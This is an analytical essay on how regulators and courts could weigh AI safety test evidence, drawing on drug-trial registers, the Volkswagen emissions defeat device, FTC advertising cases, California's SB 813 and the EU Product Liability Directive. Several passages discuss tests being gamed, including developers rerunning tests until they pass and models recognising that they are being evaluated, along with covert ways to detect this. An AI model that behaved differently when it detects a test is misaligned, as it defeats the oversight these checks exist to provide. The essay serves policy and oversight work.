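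Erick Turner and colleagues showed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 what an agency can learn from a complete list of trials. They compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, and 11 appeared in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, made the outcome look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA had judged 51% positive.

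A similar register for AI safety tests would work now, because developers can write down a test plan without agreement on how to measure harm. The developer in the example would file the number of requests, the pass mark, the model version and the grading rule before the first run, then add an entry for every further run. Developers run small tests all the time, so the duty should cover only tests they intend to use as evidence. A regulator could treat any other result as exploratory.

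A register of AI tests would be easier to cheat than the register of drug trials. A large drug trial takes years and hundreds of patients, so a company can't secretly run one to see whether it succeeds before registering it. An AI developer can send 300 requests for about $15, look at the answers, and register the test only if it likes them. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare the register with the server logs or add requests that the developer hasn't seen.

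The FDA also gets the results for individual patients, and its statisticians repeat the company's analysis. The AI equivalent would be the test transcripts and the score for each answer. A regulator can ask for those today, but no standard format is required, so its staff may have to write new software for each company. Drug companies have had to use standard formats for about a decade.

Regulators began inspecting laboratories in response to a fraud that FDA scientists discovered in the 1970s at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large American firm that tested chemicals and drugs on animals. The firm had invented results, and its staff used the abbreviation "TBD" for animals whose bodies were "too badly decomposed" to examine. Government auditors later rejected about seven in ten of the studies they checked, and a jury convicted three of the firm's former officials in 1983.

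The FDA's 1978 rules on "good laboratory practice" require a laboratory to have a written protocol for each study, keep the raw data and have a quality assurance unit separate from the people who run the study. An FDA inspector can pick a finished study and trace the numbers in the final report back to the original notes. If the laboratory refuses to let inspectors in, the FDA won't consider the study.

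That last rule would suit AI regulators. A developer could keep its methods secret, but then the test wouldn't count in its favour. With existing methods, an inspector could choose 20 of the 300 answers, find each one in the server logs, and check that the model version, the filters and the mark match the report.

In the EU, regulators may need a new law before they can inspect premises and interview people about an AI model. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can do both when it investigates certain AI systems, including systems built by the company that made the underlying model. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act contain no such power for the models themselves. An inspector who visits a company about its chatbot might be able to see the tests of the model behind it, but the company could object that the visit doesn't cover them.

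### Volkswagen and the road test

Regulators used to judge a car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, with the car on rollers. The test was public and followed the same pattern of speeds every time, so a manufacturer could program a car to recognise it.

In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published road emissions tests that it had commissioned from West Virginia University. The researchers fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so the instruments and the traffic couldn't explain why the Volkswagens emitted so much more on the road than in the laboratory.

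The gap didn't show why the Volkswagens polluted more, and the company blamed technical problems. California's regulator then changed the laboratory test slightly by repeating one section several times in a row. Emissions rose as the test went on, even though the exhaust system was warm enough to clean them. American regulators refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the test.

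According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. Outside the test, it allowed emissions of up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, in addition to much larger sums to buy back cars and compensate owners.

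The EPA told all manufacturers in September 2015 that it might add driving patterns they couldn't predict. The EU had already been preparing a compulsory road test, and began applying it to new models in September 2017. It first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. The allowance reflected the errors of portable instruments and gave manufacturers time to adapt. The EU later lowered the multiple to 1.43.

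Much of this would work for AI models now. A regulator could open ordinary customer accounts without the developer's permission, just as the West Virginia researchers drove Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission. It could then send the same requests through those accounts and through the official test setup. If the model gave more harmful answers to the apparent customers, the developer would need to explain the difference. As with the Volkswagens, the gap alone wouldn't show the cause, which could be innocent, such as different filters.

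Measuring harm in users' conversations would be the closest equivalent of a road test, but it is harder. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a request for seriously harmful help. A random sample of 300 conversations would then have a 97% chance of containing none, and finding 300 such requests would take about 3 million conversations. The developer could search for them with its filters, but would miss the same requests that the filters miss in use. Privacy law would also limit what a regulator can read. The August questions about monitoring after release at least give the AI Office a way to find out what each company looks for in real conversations.

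### Evidence before the claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, though it doesn't approve products before sale. A company that says "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it, and it usually can't justify the claim with a study done afterwards. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false and what experts in the field would expect.

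In April 2025, the FTC announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which is close to chance. Workado had also claimed that the underlying model was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the model was trained or fine-tuned to work effectively only on academic writing.

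The case ended in a settlement, which the FTC finalized in August 2025, so no court examined either figure. Workado paid no fine. It must have competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC for several years. Each later violation could cost it up to $53,088.

The FTC only had to compare an advertised number with the evidence, without deciding how accurate such a tool ought to be. That is why this mechanism already suits AI models well. In the example, an advertisement claiming "no harmful answers in 300 tests" might be literally true, but the FTC also looks at what an advertisement implies. If ordinary customers would take it to mean that the chatbot is safe for their children, the developer needs evidence for that too, and 300 single messages probably aren't enough.

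The word "safe" on its own is a harder case, because a company could argue that it is an opinion, or that everybody knows no chatbot is perfectly safe. Specific claims are easier to check, so strict enforcement could push companies towards vague language. A regulator can reduce that problem by also requiring companies to publish certain numbers, as the Texas settlement does in a limited way.

In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is false information that an AI model makes up. The Attorney General's investigation found the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

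Under the five-year agreement, if Pieces advertises a metric, it must either explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

Judging a claim that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error requires knowing how the company tested for errors and how it defined "severe". By the rule of three, showing this rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors, and someone would have to compare each summary with the patient's records. A hospital could use this calculation to question the figure before buying the software. The company could also lower the rate simply by calling fewer errors "severe".

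### Limits that need a common measure

European regulators can hold every car maker to a limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre because everyone agrees on what that quantity means. The rules also specify the test drive, including its length, the temperature, and the shares of town, country and motorway driving, and they allow for instrument error.

A comparable limit for AI might be one harmful answer in 1,000 requests. Before a regulator could enforce it, experts would have to agree on what counts as harmful, which requests to send, how long an attacker may keep trying, and how many harmful answers the grader may miss. They are not close to agreeing on all of this. Two of the automated graders compared earlier gave harm rates of 3.2% and 6.3% for the same answers, so with a legal limit of 5%, whether the models passed would depend on which grader was used.

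Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". For most dangerous abilities, no protocol is widely accepted yet. Standards will probably come first for narrow tasks with a clear result, such as taking over a simulated computer network. They will take much longer for deception, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and experts disagree about what the tests measure.

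An open letter described by Uuk urges EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' evaluation results, because the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves. That capacity would be useful even without common limits, because a regulator can make a company state its own limit and definitions before a test and then hold it to them. But the company may choose a lenient limit, and a careful company that sets a strict one is more likely to fail.

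Drug regulators often compare a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, so they don't need an absolute scale. An AI regulator could likewise send the same hidden requests to a developer's new model and its previous one, using the same harness and grader. If the new model gives harmful answers three times as often, the regulator can act on that finding even if experts disagree about the exact rates, provided the sample is large enough and the grader treats both models alike. The comparison wouldn't show that the old model was safe enough to serve as the benchmark.

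## How much weight a result or an audit should carry

Once a court or regulator has checked a test, it still has to decide how much the result should change its mind. That depends on how likely a safe model is to pass compared with a dangerous one. If a dangerous model would pass almost as often as a safe one, a pass is very weak evidence of safety, however careful the testers were.

### The arithmetic of a passed test

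Suppose a regulator thinks a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous. Safe models pass a test 95% of the time, and dangerous ones pass it 40% of the time. Among 100 safe and 100 dangerous models, 95 safe and 40 dangerous models would pass, so a model that passes has a 95 in 135 chance of being safe, or about 70%. If only 5% of dangerous models passed, the chance would be 95%.

The pass rate of safe models divided by that of dangerous ones is the *likelihood ratio*. It is about 2.4 for the weaker test and 19 for the stronger one, and it works from any starting point:

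odds of safety after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the regulator had thought the model 90% likely to be safe, passing the weaker test would raise that to about 96%. If it had started at 10%, the same result would raise that to 21%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the test's evidence is and still disagree on how likely the model is to be safe. An expert witness can report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court, much as STRmix calculates a likelihood ratio for DNA evidence.

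A failed test has a separate likelihood ratio from a passed one. In the weaker test, 5% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones fail, so a failure lowers a 50% probability that a model is safe to about 8%. A failure can therefore be strong evidence of danger even when a pass on the same test is only weak evidence of safety.

How much a clean result on the 300 requests should count depends on how "safe" and "dangerous" are defined. Suppose a safe model gives one harmful answer in 10,000 such requests. It then has a 97% chance of a clean result, meaning no harmful answers in the test. If a dangerous model is one that gives one harmful answer in 100, its chance is 4.9%, and the likelihood ratio is about 20. But if a model that gives one in 1,000 also counts as dangerous, that model has a 74% chance of a clean result, and the ratio is only 1.3. If the model was initially thought equally likely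 to be safe or dangerous, a clean result raises the probability that it is safe to 95% in the first case and 57% in the second.

For most tests, no formula gives the pass rates. Testers can estimate how often dangerous models pass by running the test on reference models that have the dangerous ability, as Kaur suggests. Otherwise an expert can only offer a judgement, preferably as a range. If models without the ability were judged 2 to 5 times as likely to pass as models with it, a pass would raise a 50% probability that a model lacks the ability to between 67% and 83%. Sometimes the decision is the same at both ends of that range.

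Ratios from several tests can be multiplied only if the tests don't share weaknesses. Passing two unrelated tests of the weaker kind would raise a 50% probability to about 85%. If the graders in both tests miss the same harmful answers, passing the second test adds much less.

### Undisclosed failed runs

All this assumes that the decision-maker sees every run. Suppose the developer runs the stronger test ten times and reports one pass. Ten tries raise a dangerous model's chance of passing at least once from 5% to about 40%, and a safe model will almost always pass at least once. The stronger test is then about as weak as the weaker one, and the reported pass supports only a 71% chance that the model is safe. With 50 runs, that chance falls to 52%, so the pass is almost no evidence of safety.

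Disclosing the other nine runs could reverse the conclusion. If they were failures, the model is almost certainly dangerous, because a safe model would almost never fail nine times out of ten.

An outsider usually doesn't know whether there were other runs. Suppose the regulator sees a single pass and thinks there is a 20% chance that this developer would have kept rerunning the test until the model passed. Then about 24% of dangerous models and 96% of safe ones would have a reported pass, and the chance that the model is safe would be 80% instead of 95%. A better test, which only 1% of dangerous models passed in a single run, would raise that chance only to 82%. A complete log showing that there was only one run would restore the 95%, so a developer with a good test has a strong reason to keep such a log.

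The same reasoning applies to a developer that tries twenty tests and publishes the most flattering result, or commissions three audits and releases one. It applies less strongly to a plaintiff's expert who shows the court only the requests that produced harmful answers, because the model did give those answers.

### Results against the developer's interest

A developer that wants good results has little reason to publish a bad one unless it believes the result is correct. Suppose that 1% of developers with safe models would report a dangerous result by mistake, and that 30% of those with dangerous models would report one, while the rest would hide the danger or never look for it. If the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the report, it is about 97% likely to be dangerous after it. The developer's bias makes such reports rarer but more believable, because the company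 has probably looked hard for an error before publishing.

American evidence law uses similar reasoning. When a witness is unavailable, a federal court may admit the witness's earlier statement if it was so contrary to their interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

Before giving a result extra weight for this reason, a court should check that the result was against the developer's interest. A high score for hacking can attract security customers, and a company may admit a small fault to appear candid about larger ones. An honest report can also be wrong. For example, OpenAI's models did worse in its "Respecting Warnings" test than in similar real work.

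### What a clean audit is worth

How much weight an audit should carry depends on how often the auditor, working the same way, would approve a company that deserved to fail. The Gujarat experiment provides rare data on this. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the pollution limit, when 59% were. If they never wrongly reported a plant as over the limit, they passed 52 plants that were over it for every 41 that were within it. A plant that passed would then have been 44% likely to be within the limit, compared with 41% for a plant chosen at random.

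The reform cut those false passes by roughly 80%. With that reduction, about 10 dirty plants would pass for every 41 clean ones, so a plant that passed would have about an 80% chance of being compliant. AI auditors may be much better or worse than Gujarat's, but nobody has published comparable figures for them. Until someone does, a court can't assume that an audit is strong evidence just because an outsider signed it.

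### California's SB 813

Legislators can also decide in advance what legal effect an audit will have. California considered several ways of doing so in SB 813, which deals with voluntary "independent verification organisations". In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of the bill, originally about patients' records, with a plan for private organisations to certify AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

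The table applies each version to a victim who has messages showing that the developer's engineers knew their filters failed in long conversations.

| Version | Effect of the certificate or audit | What happens to the victim's case |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | It probably fails, even if the engineers were careless |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care | The messages can overcome the presumption |
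| January 2026 | None stated | Ordinary negligence law applies |
| September 2026, as enacted | Relevant to the case, but not conclusive | The court considers the audit along with the messages |

Under the first version, certification was an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. Supporters argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government. According to the bill's findings, a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and reward companies for taking more care. A company would also have known its legal position before releasing a model.

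The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the legal protection from certification under the bill as "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but uses it anyway, and a car kills a pedestrian. The family couldn't sue the company or the developer for negligence. A company using certified software would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might make its conduct look intentional. Certifiers competing for clients could also lower their standards, and the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

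The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the defence was unnecessary, because a company that followed a good standard could already tell the court so. That objection seems right. A complete defence treats certification as proof that the developer was careful. Courts also see certified models mostly after something has gone wrong, so the models that reach them will include an unusually large share of the certifiers' mistakes.

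The second version, from May 2025, protected only developers, and the plaintiff could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence. This still rewarded certification without barring claims by victims who could show carelessness. But a plaintiff who alleges negligence normally has to prove it anyway, so such a presumption may change little. It would have mattered most to a victim who couldn't yet get the developer's files. According to a fiscal estimate in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the presumption could encourage lawsuits and make them more complex, and the staff cost of a day in court is about $10,500.

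LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the bill then stalled in committee until January 2026, when McNerney amended it again. The new text dropped the presumption and gave certification no stated effect in court, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. This left the matter to ordinary law, as the Consumer Attorneys had wanted, but removed the legal reward for joining a voluntary scheme. The final wording comes from a July amendment in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

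### "Relevant to, but not conclusive of"

Section 8898.4(b) of *SB 813* (2026), as reproduced from the official text by GovBuddy, covers lawsuits alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. In those cases, the fact that an audit was performed in accordance with a standard identified in the chapter "is relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The section doesn't say which side the audit helps. Mondaq calls its exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Courts may often do so, but the audit should help the victim if the auditor warned about the filters and the developer ignored the warning.

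The wording also refers to the *fact* of an audit, not its result. The July version of the clause required an audit "on the system or model", but the enacted text omits those words, so an audit of the company's internal procedures may be enough. A developer could then truthfully tell a jury that it had an audit even though nobody outside the company had tested the model. The judge should make sure the jury hears what the auditor examined and found. Even if the audit is relevant, the hearsay rule may still exclude the report.

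The Business Software Alliance objected that the bill didn't say who "identifies" a standard, or how a court should decide whether it applies to a particular model. It also feared that companies would feel forced to get voluntary audits as protection against lawsuits. It asked for a rule that going without an audit can't by itself establish negligence, fault or liability.

The legislature didn't add that rule. Under the law, failing to comply with a standard doesn't create liability on its own, but a plaintiff could still cite a missing audit as one piece of evidence. That evidence should carry little weight for now, because many careful developers won't have had an audit under a scheme that is still being set up. If audits become routine, going without one will be more suspicious.

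The enacted version seems better than the earlier ones because it lets a good audit count for more than a bad one. But it doesn't give judges and juries a way to tell the two apart, and a jury could easily give too much weight to an audit that state law calls relevant. A judge could reduce that risk by telling the jury to consider what the auditor had access to, who paid for the audit, and how likely the auditor was to find the problem in dispute.

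### The EU Product Liability Directive

European lawmakers have given more attention to cases where evidence is missing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software, without proving negligence. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

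A model released before that date generally stays under the old rules, though a substantial update may count as a new release, judging by the directive's recitals. Member states have to write the directive into national law, so the details will vary by country.

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains that claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Several rules make this easier:

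- *Disclosure.* If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets.
- *Withheld evidence.* If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product is defective.
- *Broken rules and obvious faults.* The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
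- *Complexity.* Even after disclosure, technical complexity may make a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove. The court must then presume whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The National Law Review's *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive* reports that the presumptions exist because manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the people they injure. This is true of a developer that has the transcripts of its own tests.

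In the example, the victim could ask for all 300 answers and every discarded run. According to the recitals, a defendant may have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds, such as a list of all the runs. If the developer refused an order to produce these records, it would have to prove that its product was not defective, and it would probably need the records to do so.

Even if a court presumes a defect, the victim still has to establish causation. National courts will also have to decide how much evidence makes a claim "plausible". Too low a standard could let weak claims force expensive disclosure, but too high a standard would require victims to already have the records they are requesting. One harmful conversation saved on the victim's phone should probably be enough for a court to order the developer to disclose discarded runs of tests about the same kind of harm.

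### Evidence that no longer exists

The directive's duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, which may not include deleted files. US federal courts have a separate rule for lost electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have kept the files for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace them. The table compares how the two systems treat nine failed runs that the developer doesn't produce.

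| What happened to the runs | US federal court | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer disobeys an order to hand them over | The judge may treat disputed facts as proven, or in a serious case decide the lawsuit against the developer | The court must presume a defect, which the developer can rebut |
| Staff carelessly deleted them when a lawsuit was foreseeable | The judge may only repair the damage to the victim's case, for example by letting both sides tell the jury about the loss | The presumption for withheld evidence may not apply |
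| Staff deleted them to keep them from the victim | The judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable, or decide the lawsuit against the developer | The same doubt applies, though national law may punish the deletion |

The American distinction between careless and intentional deletion makes sense as a rule about evidence. A court can infer nothing about the contents of files that staff deleted without looking at them. But if staff deleted particular runs because of what was in them, those runs were probably bad for the company. The committee that drafted the current rule gave much the same reason in 2015.

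The rule is hard on victims, though. They rarely have evidence of why somebody deleted a file, and a careless developer can end up better off than one that kept everything. Legislators could require developers to keep their test records for a fixed period and have courts presume a defect when required records are missing. That presumption would partly penalize poor record-keeping, because a missing file doesn't always mean the model is dangerous.

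### Should officials prove danger, or developers prove safety?

When the evidence is incomplete, the outcome can depend entirely on who has the burden of proof. For example, the model that passed the weaker test is 70% likely to be safe. It would stay on the market if officials had to show that it is more likely dangerous than safe, but not if the developer had to show that it is at least 95% likely to be safe.

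*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two positions on the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and recommends designing tests that would clearly persuade them and the public. One of his examples is a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

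The trial with 153 novices described earlier is the kind of evidence Righetti had in mind, although it used harmless materials. Its result was inconclusive, so it wouldn't be enough to restrict the models if officials had to prove that the models were dangerous, or to release them if developers had to prove that the models gave no dangerous help.

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on officials is that nobody can prove a model safe with today's tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Strictly requiring developers to prove safety could therefore amount to a ban, and society would lose the benefits of harmless models. It could also favour large companies, which can afford more testing, and give officials a reason to keep asking for more studies.

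One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the records and the staff. Incentives seem even more important. If officials must prove danger, a developer gains by testing badly, because a weak test finds nothing that officials could use. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to test well, since a weak test would leave it without evidence. Some potential harms are also irreversible, and proof of danger could come only after they have happened.

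Some people in the industry accept part of this argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares advanced models with aeroplanes. He wants outsiders to test the models, and officials to block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards.

Requiring developers to prove safety seems more reasonable for the few models that could cause a catastrophe than for every chatbot. Rules could require a regulator to first show a specific reason for concern, such as expert-level scores on a biology test, and then require the developer to show that its safeguards are good enough. The required level of confidence should be one that a thorough test can reach.

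The threshold for regulation affects how many companies have to meet a burden of proof. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate models based on the amount of computing used to train them, with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. A strict burden of proof would cover far more models at the lowest threshold than at the highest, which is 10,000 times larger.

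### Urgent measures, compensation and fines

The same test can justify one action but not another, because mistakes have different costs. A decision-maker that wants to minimise the expected cost should act when the probability that action is justified exceeds:

cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

Suppose a regulator is considering an urgent pause, and leaving a dangerous model on the market for a month would do nine times as much harm as removing a safe one. The regulator should then act if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. A pause is justified if the model has passed only the weaker test, which leaves a 30% chance, but not if it has passed the stronger test, which leaves 5%. If the danger is that the model could help someone make biological weapons, the harm could be so much greater that even 5% would be too high.

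A low threshold makes sense only if the measure is temporary and the regulator uses the time to learn more. If the paused model then passed the stronger test, and the two tests had no weakness in common, the chance that it was dangerous would fall from 30% to about 2%. The regulator should then let it back on the market.

In a civil lawsuit, a mistake in either direction leaves somebody with a loss they shouldn't bear, so the two errors are roughly equally bad. The formula then gives a threshold of 50%, which matches the usual "more likely than not" standard. For a fine, wrongly punishing a company may be worse than letting a guilty one go. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. In EU competition cases, the courts give companies the benefit of the doubt, and they may well do the same for fines under the AI Act.

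A 30% chance that a model is dangerous does not mean a 30% chance that its developer owes compensation or deserves a fine, because those also depend on other facts. Suppose an outsider gets ten harmful answers from 300 new requests about poisons. That might be enough for the European Commission to order a temporary measure, but compensation would also require proof of causation, and a fine would require proof of a breach and of intent or negligence.
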